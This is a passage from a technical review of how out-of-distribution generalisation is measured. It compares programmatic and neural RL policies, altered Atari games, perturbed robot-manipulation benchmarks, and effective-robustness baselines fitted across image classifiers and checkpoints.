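| Runs that solved all 100 training positions | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Runs that solved all 100 test positions | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |

The state machines do much better on the gap and the retained fraction. The neural networks do slightly better on the average test score, because they did so much better in training that they could lose most of their performance and still match the state machines. Rajabpour and colleagues point out this conflict and conclude that parking is difficult for both kinds of policy.

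The state machines' results were also very uneven, which the averages don't show. The two that fully mastered the training task also solved every position in the harder test, and they account for about 42% of the group's test successes. The other 28 succeeded only about 10% of the time, so most attempts to train a state machine produced a poor driver.

Both state machines that mastered the training task also generalised, but none of the six neural networks that mastered it did. If the kind of policy made no difference, a split this extreme would occur by chance one time in 28. This is some evidence that a state machine generalises better once it has learned the task, though it rests on two runs. Across all the runs, the results hardly differ, with two successes out of 30 for state machines and none out of 15 for neural networks.

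A matched comparison would need the neural networks' test scores from earlier in training. If the networks scored less than 0.16 on the tighter spaces when their training success reached 0.26, the state machines would have a real advantage in generalisation.

The re-run also changed the task. The original benchmark had only a safety check, which rejected policies that crashed or left the permitted area, so Rajabpour and colleagues had to design a reward for the neural networks. The reward included a large bonus for reaching the exit, an equally large penalty for unsafe actions, and a smaller penalty at each step that grew with the distance to the exit. The neural networks could also choose only from a few evenly spaced control values. A different reward or finer controls might have changed the networks' results.

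### Whether the form of the policy matters

In the original comparisons, programs and neural networks differed in several ways at once. The example program for the accelerator used two of the car's 29 sensors, while the neural driver received all of them. The programs had PID controllers or loops built in, and some started from a working controller. Any of these differences could affect generalisation, so the experiments could not isolate the effect of writing a policy as a program.

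The re-runs do not isolate the effect of using programs instead of neural networks either. Rajabpour and colleagues adjusted the neural networks until many of them generalised, which refutes the claim that neural networks cannot generalise on these tasks. They did not test programs and neural networks under every combination of reward, sensors and starting point. Such an experiment could show how much each factor contributes and whether programs still have an advantage under the same conditions.

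The 2025 paper argued mainly that the common benchmarks are too easy to reveal what programs can do. *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* puts more weight on uncontrolled differences between experiments and explains generalisation by two conditions, expressivity and discoverability. Expressivity means that the network or programming language can represent a policy that generalises, and discoverability means that the learning algorithm can find it. On this account, the programs and neural networks in the earlier studies could represent similar policies, and the changes to training helped the neural networks find the ones that generalise.

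LEAPS also had a discoverability problem. On the small Harvester grids it scored 0.45, compared with 0.90 for the convolutional network. Trivedi and colleagues could write a program by hand that solved the task, but it was longer and more complicated than most of the random programs LEAPS had learned from.

Discoverability, however, combines training performance and generalisation, which a matched comparison tries to separate. A search can fail because it never finds a policy that does well in training, as happened to the recurrent network on StairClimber. It can also find a policy with a perfect training score that fails on new tasks, as happened to the same network in Maze. In the second case, policies that generalise and policies that don't can have the same training score, so the result depends on which kind the algorithm tends to find first. Writing policies as programs may well influence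 that tendency, even if a neural network could represent the same behaviour.

### A maze that requires a queue

Rajabpour and colleagues also propose a benchmark, SparseMaze, that should favour programs for a clearer reason. Programs can easily use data structures such as stacks and queues, which store items and return them in a fixed order, but neural networks often struggle to learn to use them. SparseMaze is a version of the Karel maze with corridors two cells wide, so the robot does not always have a wall beside it to follow. To find the shortest route, the robot must keep track of the places it has visited or still has to explore.

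They trained a recurrent network on 20×20 mazes and tested it on 100×100 ones. They generated the program with FunSearch, in which a language model repeatedly proposes and improves code. After 21 rounds, FunSearch produced breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that uses a queue to explore nearby cells before more distant ones. The program scored 1.00 on both sizes of maze, and the network scored 0.09 and 0.11.

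Since the network never learned the small mazes, its result on the large ones is almost no evidence about generalisation. The experiment suggests that the program was much easier to find, but the two methods were given different problems. The program could read the position of every wall and of the goal, and it planned its whole route before the robot moved. The network was meant to sense only the cells around the robot. Breadth-first search had also probably appeared many times in the language model's training data, while the network had to learn from rewards alone.

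A fairer version would give both policies the same information, either the full map or only the nearby cells. It would also train them on mazes small enough for the network to learn, so that both could reach a high training score before being tested on larger mazes.

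## Ready-trained agents compared on altered tasks

Researchers who want to compare many kinds of policy often download trained ones instead of training their own. This takes much less compute and lets them test policies that few groups have the resources to train. But they cannot control how well each policy learned its original task, which makes a fall in its score on an altered task harder to interpret.

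### Atari games with simpler rules

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* tested trained agents on 32 altered versions of 17 Atari games. Its benchmark, HackAtari, alters a game by overwriting values in memory while the game runs. In Pong, for example, the computer opponent follows the ball, so a policy can learn to watch the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. HackAtari can freeze the opponent whenever the ball moves towards the policy's side, which breaks the link between the opponent's paddle and the ball without making the game harder. Other versions stop the traffic in Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, or remove the monkeys and coconuts that threaten the player in Kangaroo.

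The researchers mostly chose simplifications because a policy that fails on a harder task may just lack the extra skill. To check that the changes did not make the games harder, they recruited about 130 people to play one of 15 games each. The participants practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and an altered version for 15 minutes each. Average performance was better on the altered version in 13 games. It was slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars that constantly chase the player, and more clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze was different.

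The table gives scores on four original games and their altered versions. C51, M-DQN and i-DQN are refinements of DQN. IMPALA is a learning algorithm that gathers experience from many copies of a game, and the IMPALA network used on Procgen is named after it.

| | Pong, frozen opponent | Freeway, stopped cars | Breakout, recoloured player and ball | Kangaroo, no dangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 to −15 | 27 to 0 | 123 to 4 | 9,669 to 19 |
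| C51 | 5 to −13 | 32 to 0 | 41 to 2 | 7,456 to 6 |
| M-DQN | 20 to −16 | 34 to 0 | 284 to 15 | 13,588 to 81 |
| i-DQN | 19 to −18 | 33 to 0 | 259 to 8 | 14,269 to 15 |
| PPO | 18 to −15 | 31 to 8 | 391 to 4 | 13,525 to 0 |
| IMPALA | 9 to 6 | 33 to 35 | 303 to 76 | 6,244 to 0 |
| People | −15 to −12 | 18 to 36 | 8 to 10 | 460 to 2,431 |
| Random play | −21 to −21 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 0 to 0 |

To summarise such results, the researchers calculate a performance change (PC) from the floor-adjusted scores:

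$$PC = \frac{(T - F_T) - (S - F_S)}{|S - F_S|}$$

Here $F_S$ and $F_T$ are the random floors on the original and altered games. For a policy that beats random play on the original game, PC is the floor-adjusted fraction minus one. A PC of −1 means the policy scores the same as random play on the altered game.

The separate floors make a large difference in Asterix, where random play scores 219 on the original and 2,063 on the altered version. M-DQN's score fell by only 10%, from 5,116 to 4,594, but its margin over random play fell by 48%. Subtracting the floors does not correct for a change in how many points each success earns. If the alteration makes every object worth about nine times as much, as the random scores suggest, M-DQN kept only about 5% of its margin.

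### The smallest drop and the highest score

SCoBots had the smallest overall drop in performance, about 20%. These agents extract the objects on the screen and their properties, then use a decision tree to choose an action. IMPALA lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games in the human study, but it stayed above human level on average across all the altered games.

Both results about IMPALA are possible because it scored so high on the original games. In altered Breakout, it lost three quarters of its margin over random play but still scored 76, compared with 30.5 on the original for the professional game testers who provide the human reference. IMPALA beat the testers' original scores in only five of the 15 altered games, but its average is raised by some very large wins, such as 171,169 to 10,250 in StarGunner.

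The researchers caution that performance change "does not allow for comparing the performances of the different agents", so SCoBots' small drop does not mean they play the altered games best. IMPALA's high average does not show that it generalises best either, since a policy can score well on altered games because it is very good at the originals.

Some of SCoBots' robustness comes from their inputs, as it did for some of the programs in the previous section. SCoBots work from a list of objects and positions, which barely changes when the player is recoloured, so recolouring hardly creates a new task for them. When the rules changed instead, agents that worked from objects also performed much worse in most games.

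Scores on individual games can be more informative than these averages, because some agents had similar original scores. IMPALA, i-DQN and M-DQN all scored 33 or 34 in ordinary Freeway, but when the cars stopped, IMPALA scored 35 and the other two scored almost nothing. Better training cannot explain this difference or the result in Pong, where IMPALA did worse than four of the other five agents in the original game but much better than all five against the frozen opponent.

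The cause is harder to identify. The researchers suggest that IMPALA's varied experience and smoother updates may help. Its network could also matter, but they describe PPO's network inconsistently. In the main text, every agent except IMPALA uses a small standard network, but in the appendix, PPO has an IMPALA-style one. They also had to test IMPALA with different software.

### Comparing agents with beginners

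In Kangaroo, River Raid and Bank Heist, people scored below every tested deep agent on the original game but above all of them on the altered version. In River Raid, which HackAtari altered by restricting when the player can shoot, people's score rose from 2,407 to 13,223, while every deep agent fell from more than 11,000 to less than 1,700. These reversals are the study's best evidence that the agents had learned something narrower than people had, because the agents were far ahead in the original games.

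The percentage changes for people are less reliable. The participants had practised for at most 15 minutes before their first scored session, while most of the agents had trained for 200 million frames, or about 900 hours of play. The participants also played the altered version last, so part of their improvement may come from practice. This makes people look more adaptable than they were, but it does not explain why agents fell to nearly zero in Kangaroo.

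Small margins over random play cause further problems. In Boxing, people averaged −2.75 on the original and −0.93 on the altered version, which the formula counts as a 53% improvement, although random play scored above 1 on both. In Bowling, IMPALA's score rose from 45 to 62, but the formula gives a 57% drop because the random score rose from 63 to 90. The 63 is probably a mistake, since an earlier study put random play at 23, and the 63 and its confidence interval match PPO's result for a different version of Bowling. If the random score on the original were 23, IMPALA's drop would be 230%.

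### One change in the middle of a robot's task

LIBERO-MAX, the test of fourteen robot policies described earlier, allows a more controlled comparison because its paired runs begin identically. Zhang and colleagues first ran each episode undisturbed and recorded the policy's actions. They restored the starting state and replayed those actions until the gripper first came near a chosen object. Then they made one change, such as moving the target, shifting the camera, adding noise to the images or placing an obstacle in the way, and the policy had to continue.

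Each pair of runs has four possible outcomes. The table counts them for three policies, with 8,000 pairs per policy.

| | SmolVLA | FastWAM | MolmoAct2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in both runs | 916 | 1,688 | 5,091 |
| Success only without the change | 1,170 | 1,672 | 1,336 |
| Success only with the change | 287 | 234 | 264 |
| Failure in both runs | 5,627 | 4,406 | 1,309 |
| Success rate without and with the change | 26.1%, 15.0% | 42.0%, 24.0% | 80.3%, 66.9% |
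| Relative drop in success rate | 42.3% | 42.8% | 16.7% |
| Share of solved episodes lost | 56.1% | 49.8% | 20.8% |

SmolVLA looks more robust than MolmoAct2 when the drop is measured in percentage points, because SmolVLA had few successes to lose. Measuring the relative drop removes this advantage.

The share of solved episodes lost is larger than the relative drop because some episodes succeed only with the change. Let $n_{11}$ be the number of pairs with two successes, $n_{10}$ the number with success only in the undisturbed run, and $n_{01}$ the number with success only in the changed run. Then

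$$1 - \frac{T}{S} = \frac{n_{10} - n_{01}}{n_{11} + n_{10}}, \qquad \text{share lost} = \frac{n_{10}}{n_{11} + n_{10}}$$

The relative drop subtracts new successes from lost ones, while the share lost leaves out new successes. SmolVLA lost 1,170 successes and gained 287, so its total fell by only 883. MolmoAct2 gained a similar number, 264, but that is small compared with the 6,427 episodes it solved undisturbed. FastWAM comes last by relative drop, slightly behind SmolVLA, but SmolVLA comes last by share of solved episodes lost.

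The share of solved episodes lost is also biased, because a change can alter the outcome of an episode without making the task harder. After a camera shift, the policy HiMem-WAM failed on 66 episodes it had solved and solved 67 it had failed. Its success rate stayed at about 73%, yet it lost 9% of its solved episodes. This bias is likely to be larger for weak policies. If a policy had the same chance p of solving every episode, and the change only redrew each outcome at random, it would lose a share 1 − p of its successes. That would be 74% for a policy with SmolVLA's success rate and 20% for one with MolmoAct2's. Real episodes differ in difficulty, so the effect should be smaller, but some of SmolVLA's 56% loss may just reflect its low success rate.

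### What counts as the starting score

The undisturbed runs in LIBERO-MAX are already an out-of-distribution test, since Zhang and colleagues took them from two benchmarks that modify the standard LIBERO tasks. In a separate check on 200 standard episodes, SmolVLA succeeded 85% of the time, about 59 points more than in the undisturbed runs. SmolVLA has the smallest drop in the benchmark when disturbances are added, but its total drop from the standard tasks is about 70 points.

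The timing of the change also affects the drop. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes with the usual camera view, with a shifted view from the start, and with the same shift partway through. The policy X-VLA succeeded 68.2%, 1.3% and 12.4% of the time, respectively, and π0.5 succeeded 79.5%, 51.3% and 55.3% of the time. Both policies did better when the shift came later, probably because they had already made progress under the familiar view. A late change can therefore make a policy look more robust than it would be if it faced the new conditions throughout.

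The same trained network can have different drops depending on how researchers run it. Many robot policies plan several actions at a time and carry out some of them before looking at the scene again. Zhang and colleagues varied this number on 800 pairs. X-VLA's score fell from 21.9% to 10.8%, or 11.1 points, when it looked again after every two actions, and from 60.4% to 39.2%, or 21.1 points, when it looked again after every 16. The second setting gave much higher scores with and without the change, but nearly twice the drop. Since the network had the same training in both cases, the smaller drop cannot mean that it had learned more general skills.

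Cleaning up the camera images gave a more convincing improvement. In 300 episodes with image noise, a simple filter raised X-VLA's success rate from 40.7% to 47.7% after the noise began. Without the added noise, the rate barely changed, from 66.7% to 67.0%. The comparison is close to matched, because the policy and its starting score are practically the same. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 3.0 to 11.3 points, so the filter probably helped with the noise itself, though perhaps only slightly.

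### Robot policies after further training

Studies that give robot policies more training also report tests under changed conditions. In *DRILL* (Kang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), policies practise inside a world model, a network that predicts what the robot's camera will see after each action. World models usually learn to predict images accurately, but DRILL adjusts its world model so that policies that practise in it do better in the real simulator.

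The study's main results give success rates on standard tasks but report robustness only as relative drops under changed conditions. If the drops refer to the same set of long LIBERO tasks as the success rates, the success rates under changed conditions can be estimated. The table compares the stronger version of DRILL with two earlier methods that also use world models.

| Method | Success on standard tasks | Average relative drop | Estimated success under changed conditions |
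|---|---|---|---|
| WMPO | 64.2% | 30.2% | 44.8% |
| RLVR-World | 70.8% | 25.6% | 52.7% |
| DRILL | 81.3% | 18.6% | 66.2% |

DRILL did best on every measure, so it is the obvious choice for these tasks. Whether it generalises better is less clear, because the three methods lie within half a point of one line:

$$T = 1.25S - 35.4$$

On this line, as on the invented line with a negative intercept, better-trained policies retain a larger fraction of their success. We would therefore expect DRILL to have a smaller relative drop even if all three methods generalised equally well for a given score on standard tasks, though three points are too few to establish the line.

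Training WMPO for longer would not provide a matched comparison, because its success rate rose to 65.1% at most when Kang and colleagues gave it extra updates. It would be easier to save a DRILL policy when it first reaches 64% on the standard tasks and test it under the changed conditions. If that policy scored well above 45%, DRILL would have a real advantage in generalisation.

In *π_RL*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) ask whether gains from reinforcement learning carry over to changed conditions. They start with π0 and π0.5, two policies that learned from human demonstrations, and train them further with PPO. PPO requires the probability of each action, which is hard to calculate for these policies because they produce actions by gradually refining random noise. Chen and colleagues solve this by adding more randomness to the refinement steps during training. In one version of the method,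 they remove the added randomness after training, so success rates recorded during training may differ from those of the finished policy.

They report that reinforcement learning improved performance both on the training tasks and under changed conditions, and conclude that it produced "genuine policy enhancement rather than narrow overfitting". The improvement under changed conditions shows that the policies did not only memorise their training tasks, but it may be no larger than their improvement on those tasks would predict.

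In their experiments, policies that started from only a few demonstrations performed about as well after reinforcement learning as policies trained on the full set. Comparing one policy of each kind under changed conditions would show whether reinforcement learning generalises better than extra demonstrations when both lead to the same training score.

### Policies with the same starting score

Some of the fourteen policies in LIBERO-MAX had almost the same success rate on the unaltered tasks, so we can compare their performance on the altered ones more fairly.

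| Policies | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 and DM0.5 | 79.7%, 79.8% | 65.7%, 62.1% |
| HiMem-WAM and VLA-JEPA | 73.0%, 73.5% | 57.7%, 54.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT and DiT4DiT | 64.3%, 65.1% | 43.2%, 39.4% |

In each pair, the first policy had a slightly lower starting score but scored between 3 and 4 points higher after the change. With 8,000 episodes per policy, differences of this size are unlikely to be due to chance. A higher starting score cannot explain them either, so the first policy in each pair handled this mixture of changes better.

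However, a benchmark with more moving targets and less image noise could reverse the order of DiT4DiT and OpenVLA-OFT. DiT4DiT lost 68 points when the images became noisy, compared with 28 for OpenVLA-OFT, but it lost 35 points when the target moved, compared with 42 for OpenVLA-OFT.

These comparisons also cannot show why one policy did better. The policies differ in training data and in size, from under half a billion adjustable parameters to about 7 billion. FastWAM was trained on clean LIBERO demonstrations, while π0.5 had previously been trained on many kinds of robot and web data. If only one policy's training included similar camera shifts, a test with a shifted camera may be out of distribution for the other policy alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore decline to attribute their results to the policies' designs.

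Testing more episodes does not solve this problem. Zhang and colleagues point out that their confidence intervals do not account for differences in training. Each released policy usually comes from a single training run, and another run of the same method might respond differently to the changes. HiMem-WAM, for instance, has a memory of earlier stages of its task and handled camera shifts unusually well. To find out whether the memory was responsible, researchers would have to train several copies with it and several without it on the same data, then compare them at equal starting scores.

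## Adjusting for training performance across many models

Some of the robot policies in LIBERO-MAX happened to have almost equal starting scores. When starting scores differ, researchers can remove the influence of training performance in two ways. They can save copies of each model during training and compare copies with the same score, or they can fit a line to the scores of many models and measure how far each model lies above or below it. Fitting a line uses every model, but the result depends on which models and test sets are included.

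### Effective robustness

The fitted-line method comes from image classification. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 models built for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Here S is a model's accuracy on the standard ImageNet test images, and T is its accuracy on images collected differently.

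Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary models. One scores 80% on the standard images and 75% on the new ones, and the other scores 90% and 76%. The second model is slightly better on the new images, but one would expect a larger lead from a model that is 10 points better on the standard ones. To find out how large, they used 78 baseline models whose designers had done nothing special to make them robust. On ImageNetV2, which repeats the original test set with new photographs, these models' accuracy on the standard images predicted their accuracy on the new ones almost perfectly.

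The relationship is a straight line only after a logit transformation, which replaces an accuracy x with the logarithm of its odds, x / (1 − x). A straight line in ordinary percentages could predict accuracies above 100%, and the transformation prevents this. The predicted accuracy β(S) satisfies

$$\ln\frac{\beta(S)}{1-\beta(S)} = w\ln\frac{S}{1-S} + b$$

where the baseline models determine w and b. Effective robustness is the difference between the actual and predicted accuracy:

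$$\rho = T - \beta(S)$$

Suppose the odds of a correct answer halve on the new images for the baseline models (w = 1 and b = −ln 2). A model with 80% standard accuracy gets four images right for each one wrong, so it should get two right for each one wrong on the new images, or 66.7%. The first imaginary model scored 75%, so its effective robustness is +8.3 points. The second model's predicted accuracy is 81.8%, and its effective robustness is −5.8 points.

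A model's effective robustness can rise even when its accuracy falls on both the original and the new images. If a baseline model scored 90% on the original images and 81.8% on the new ones, and a modified version scored 80% and 75%, effective robustness would rise from 0 to 8.3 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the modified model's accuracy on the new images minus the baseline model's, or −6.8 points in this example. They found this pattern in models trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to images. On a test that uses the worst of several neighbouring video frames, these models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but relative robustness averaged −8.5 points for the ones based on a common network called ResNet-50.

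Most of the special techniques tested added little or no effective robustness on naturally collected images. Training on much more varied data sometimes helped, typically by 1 or 2 points, but one network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23.

A partial correlation makes a similar adjustment by measuring the relationship between two variables after removing what a third predicts about each. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), larger image models lost less accuracy when the images changed. In one family of models, however, the partial correlation between size and accuracy on changed images was −0.36 after adjusting for standard accuracy, so the larger models did better on those images only because their standard accuracy was higher.

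Taori and colleagues measure S on the standard ImageNet test images, which a model can't memorise because it isn't trained on them. A policy can memorise its training levels, so for an out-of-distribution test of policies, the closer equivalent of S is the score on held-out levels from the training distribution.

### Models with different training data

Effective robustness is ambiguous for models trained on different data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned images. On ImageNetV2, the YFCC models seemed more robust when S was ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models did when S was accuracy on held-out YFCC images.

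Each group looks better when S comes from the other group's data. A model scores lower on images unlike its training data, so the line predicts a lower score on the new images too. The model then scores above that prediction.

Shi and colleagues' remedy is to predict T from both accuracies at once. If x and y are a model's accuracies on the two standard test sets, the baseline becomes

$$\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\beta} = w_x\ln\frac{x}{1-x} + w_y\ln\frac{y}{1-y} + b$$

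which is a plane instead of a line. To fit it, they also trained models on mixtures of the two datasets. They repeated the analysis with LAION, another collection of captioned images. The table gives average effective robustness in percentage points over four sets of new images.

| Comparison | Models trained on | ImageNet accuracy only | Both accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet | −1.57 | 0.07 |
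| | YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| | LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |

The apparent advantage of the captioned datasets nearly disappears. For the LAION comparison on ImageNet-R, which contains art, cartoons and other renditions, a single line explained 22% of the variation in accuracy, while the plane explained 98%.

The averages are near zero partly because Shi and colleagues fitted the plane to the same models. A second accuracy also indicates which data a model trained on, so adjusting for it could hide a real difference between the groups. Models left out of the fit are a better check. For LAION models that Shi and colleagues downloaded, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although it was still 7.5 points on ImageNet-R.

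The remedy requires a test set for each model's training data, so researchers can't use it directly when that data is private, which is a serious limitation in robotics. The reversal between FastWAM and π0.5 in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, for example, may partly reflect how closely the standard tasks match each policy's training data.

### When the scores do not form a line

ImageNet-A consists of photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 score near chance on it, while among stronger models, ImageNet-A accuracy rises steeply with ImageNet accuracy. Because the relationship bends sharply, a single line fitted to all the models would give misleading residuals on both sides of the bend.

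Misleading cues can bend or even reverse the usual upward relationship between accuracy on standard tests and accuracy out of distribution. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) used coloured digits whose colour usually, but not always, indicated the right answer. Some training labels were wrong, and among networks trained until they fitted even those labels, higher accuracy on the standard images went with lower accuracy when colour became less reliable. Stopping training earlier restored the upward line. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found a moon-shaped relationship with similar cues, and *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) found inverse relationships outside artificial examples. CoinRun with a displaced coin could behave in the same way, since a policy that gets better at running right will score higher in training without necessarily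 getting more of the displaced coins.

### A gap that closed with longer training

*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) compared the two adjustments on the same set of vision transformers, image networks in which each part of the image draws information from other parts. Attention maps record which parts draw on which. A new network can learn to copy a trained teacher's attention maps while learning everything else from scratch, or it can start with all the teacher's weights and continue training (fine-tuning). In 2024, Li and colleagues found that the copying networks were nearly as accurate as the fine-tuned ones on standard images but less robust.

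Ponnock repeated the comparison with smaller networks and 100 ImageNet classes, using three random seeds per method. In this study, "effective robustness" means the retained fraction (accuracy on new images divided by standard accuracy), averaged over four sets of new images. Ponnock decided in advance to count a difference above 0.01 as a gap.

Training stopped when standard accuracy had not improved noticeably for 25 epochs (passes through the training data). Ponnock later repeated the three copying runs without this rule, so they completed all 300 epochs.

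| Seed | Copying run stopped at epoch | Fine-tuning's lead at that point | Lead after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145 | 0.058 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 220 | 0.032 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 290 | 0.018 | 0.011 |

The gap fell below the threshold for two seeds and ended just above it for the third. The repeated runs matched the originals exactly up to the point where the originals stopped, so the extra training caused the change.

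The networks had copied the attention maps almost perfectly by the time training stopped, and further training hardly changed the maps. Ponnock also added a penalty that forced the attention patterns to become more varied. The penalty had no detectable effect on the retained fraction at equal accuracy, although with three seeds an effect of a few points could have gone unnoticed. Poor copying is therefore unlikely to have caused the original gap.

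Full training did not remove every difference. On images with artificial noise, blur and similar damage, the fine-tuned network retained about 0.75 of its accuracy, compared with 0.71 for the copying networks. This comparison included only one fine-tuned network.

### Opposite trends from the same models

Across 15 copying runs, including 12 with the attention penalty, the retained fraction correlated almost perfectly with the epoch at which training stopped (r = +0.978). Ponnock then calculated effective robustness as a distance from a fitted line, much as Taori and colleagues had defined it. This measure correlated negatively with the stopping epoch, with r between −0.56 and −0.85 depending on which models served as the baseline.

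Both trends can be true because the two measures compare the models with different standards. In the example where new images halve the odds of a correct answer, if further training raises a network's accuracy from 80% to 90% on the standard images and from 70% to 81% on the new ones, its retained fraction rises from 0.875 to 0.90. But the baseline prediction for the new images rises from 66.7% to 81.8%, so effective robustness falls from +3.3 points to −0.8. The network improved on the new images, but by less than a typical model with the same gain in standard accuracy.

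The choice of measure reversed the comparison at the early stopping points. Measured by distance from the line, the copying networks were more robust than the fine-tuned ones for seeds 0 and 1. The line is uncertain because Ponnock had only 24 models, with standard accuracies between 82% and 89%, and added this analysis after seeing the main results.

This conflict does not arise between two models with the same S, because dividing both test scores by the same number, or subtracting the same prediction from both, cannot change their order.

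### Matched comparisons from saved checkpoints

Ponnock saved a copy of every network, called a checkpoint, every five epochs. A network that finished at 89% standard accuracy also had checkpoints at 82%, 85% and 88%. Ponnock could therefore compare fine-tuned and copying networks at nearly equal standard accuracy.

At the copying networks' final accuracies, fine-tuning led by 2.4 points of retained fraction for seed 0, trailed by 1.5 for seed 1 and led by 0.5 for seed 2. At about 88% accuracy, it led by 0.4 points for seed 0, trailed by 0.3 for seed 1 and led by 0.5 for seed 2. These last three differences were all within the threshold.

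The earlier comparisons were noisy because the copying networks varied so much. At about 82.5% accuracy, three runs that differed only in their random seed retained between 43.7% and 48.0%. A researcher with a single matched pair could easily have mistaken this variation for an effect of the method.

Stopping rules add to the problem. Ponnock's rule was designed for accuracy that peaks, but accuracy kept rising by amounts smaller than the noise in each measurement, so whether 25 epochs looked flat depended largely on chance. At epoch 144, seeds 0 and 1 had about the same accuracy, but seed 0 stopped at epoch 145 and seed 1 continued to 220. The retained fraction was still rising around seed 0's stopping point, gaining 3.5 points over one 55-epoch stretch while standard accuracy gained 1.2.

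Early stopping also removes checkpoints that a matched comparison needs. Without the full-length runs, Ponnock would have had no copying network at 88% accuracy for two of the three seeds.

### Correlations across thousands of policies

In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) trained 11,520 policies to control a simulated robot finger. Each policy received visual input through one of 240 encoders, networks already trained to compress a camera image into ten numbers. The encoders were trained on images of cubes in eight colours, and the policies then learned to reach or push cubes in four of those colours.

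The first test used colours that the encoder had seen but the policy had not. On both tasks, policies with higher training rewards tended to earn higher rewards in this test. The second test used colours that neither the encoder nor the policy had seen, and the correlation with training reward disappeared.

A fitted line would therefore be useful for the first test but not for the second. If training reward doesn't predict the test score, the line is flat and every policy has the same predicted score, so effective robustness ranks the policies exactly as the test score does. But nearly all the policies had learned their tasks, so the second result may not hold for poorly trained ones.

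The encoder probably matters more in the second test because the policy depends on the numbers the encoder produces. Träuble and colleagues trained small networks to read facts such as the cube's position from those numbers. These networks' performance on images with unfamiliar colours was a good predictor of the policies' rewards under similar changes.

Träuble and colleagues also made an adjustment that doesn't require fitting a line. Some encoders are "disentangled", meaning that each number they output tracks a separate feature of the scene, and policies using them did slightly better in the first test. The researchers measured how accurately a small network could read the scene from each encoder's output. They then predicted the success of each encoder's policies from the success of policies using the five encoders with the most similar accuracy. After they subtracted this prediction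 from the actual success, the advantage of disentanglement disappeared.

One of their changes, a penalty on large weights in the policy's first layer, improved generalisation more clearly. It lowered training rewards but generally raised rewards in both tests, so better training can't explain the improvement.

### Recent robot policies

Searches of arXiv found no study from 2025 or 2026 that fitted a baseline to policies in this way or compared their checkpoints at equal training scores. The closest results come from finished policies with similar scores on standard tasks. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), CogACT and AVA-VLA succeeded 94% and 95% of the time on standard tasks, but 58.3% and 49.7% after changes such as hidden objects or delayed actions. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) compared six policies that scored within 1.6 points of each other on standard tasks. Three of them, OpenPI, GR00T-N1.7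 and FastWAM, averaged 85.3%, 75.1% and 70.7% under changed conditions.

Scores near 100% can look more similar than they are. A policy that succeeds 97% of the time has about 32 successes per failure, while one at 98.6% has about 70. On the logit scale, the gap between them is as large as the gap between 50% and 69%.

The LIBERO-MAX scores allow a rough version of the fitted-line method. A logit fit to the nine policies' scores from the previous section has a slope of 0.99, and the changes multiply the odds of success by about 0.45. The table shows five of the nine.

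| Policy | Without the change | With the change | Predicted | Effective robustness | Retained fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 26.1% | 15.0% | 13.7% | +1.3 | 0.57 |
| FastWAM | 42.0% | 24.0% | 24.5% | −0.5 | 0.57 |
| DiT4DiT | 65.1% | 39.4% | 45.4% | −6.0 | 0.61 |
| HiMem-WAM | 73.0% | 57.7% | 54.6% | +3.1 | 0.79 |
| MolmoAct2 | 80.3% | 66.9% | 64.4% | +2.5 | 0.83 |

SmolVLA and MolmoAct2 retain very different fractions of their success, but both lie slightly above the line. Their order above it is unreliable because SmolVLA is so much weaker than the other policies that it pulls the line towards itself. Leaving SmolVLA out of the fit changes the two values to +3.1 and +1.8. DiT4DiT's shortfall is larger, though it partly reflects the mixture of changes in the benchmark. The settings of each change also matter. Zhang and colleagues applied each kind of change in two versions,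 and for every policy, success differed by 12 points or more between the two versions of at least one change.

The result can also depend on the shape of the baseline. RL4VLA, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, compared robot policies trained by reinforcement learning with policies trained to imitate demonstrations. The reinforcement learning policies scored about 94% on familiar tasks and 75% on unfamiliar ones, while the imitation policies scored about 78% and 55%. The reinforcement learning policies therefore had a smaller drop and retained a larger fraction of their score. But their odds of success on unfamiliar tasks were about a fifth of their odds on familiar ones, compared with about a third for the imitation policies. If the baseline assumes that every policy's odds are multiplied by the same factor, the reinforcement learning policies generalised worse.

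A reinforcement learning checkpoint with a score of 78% would help to settle this, but the original release included only the final policy. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had to repeat the training to get earlier checkpoints for a different purpose.

### What equal scores leave uncontrolled

An early checkpoint from a strong method is a different kind of policy from a fully trained one from a weaker method, even if their training scores are equal. Suppose both succeed 60% of the time in training. The early checkpoint may have a rough skill that works 60% of the time on every level, while the fully trained policy may have memorised 60% of the levels and fail on the rest. The early checkpoint will probably do better on new levels, but the weaker method might have produced a similar policy halfway through its own training.

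The training schedule can also matter. Most training programs gradually reduce the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the network. Ponnock compared a fine-tuned network partway through this process with one that had completed a shorter schedule. Their standard accuracies were 87.1% and 87.2%, but the unfinished network retained 2 points more. If early checkpoints generally have this advantage, a matched comparison will favour the method that trains better, because that method supplies the earlier checkpoint.

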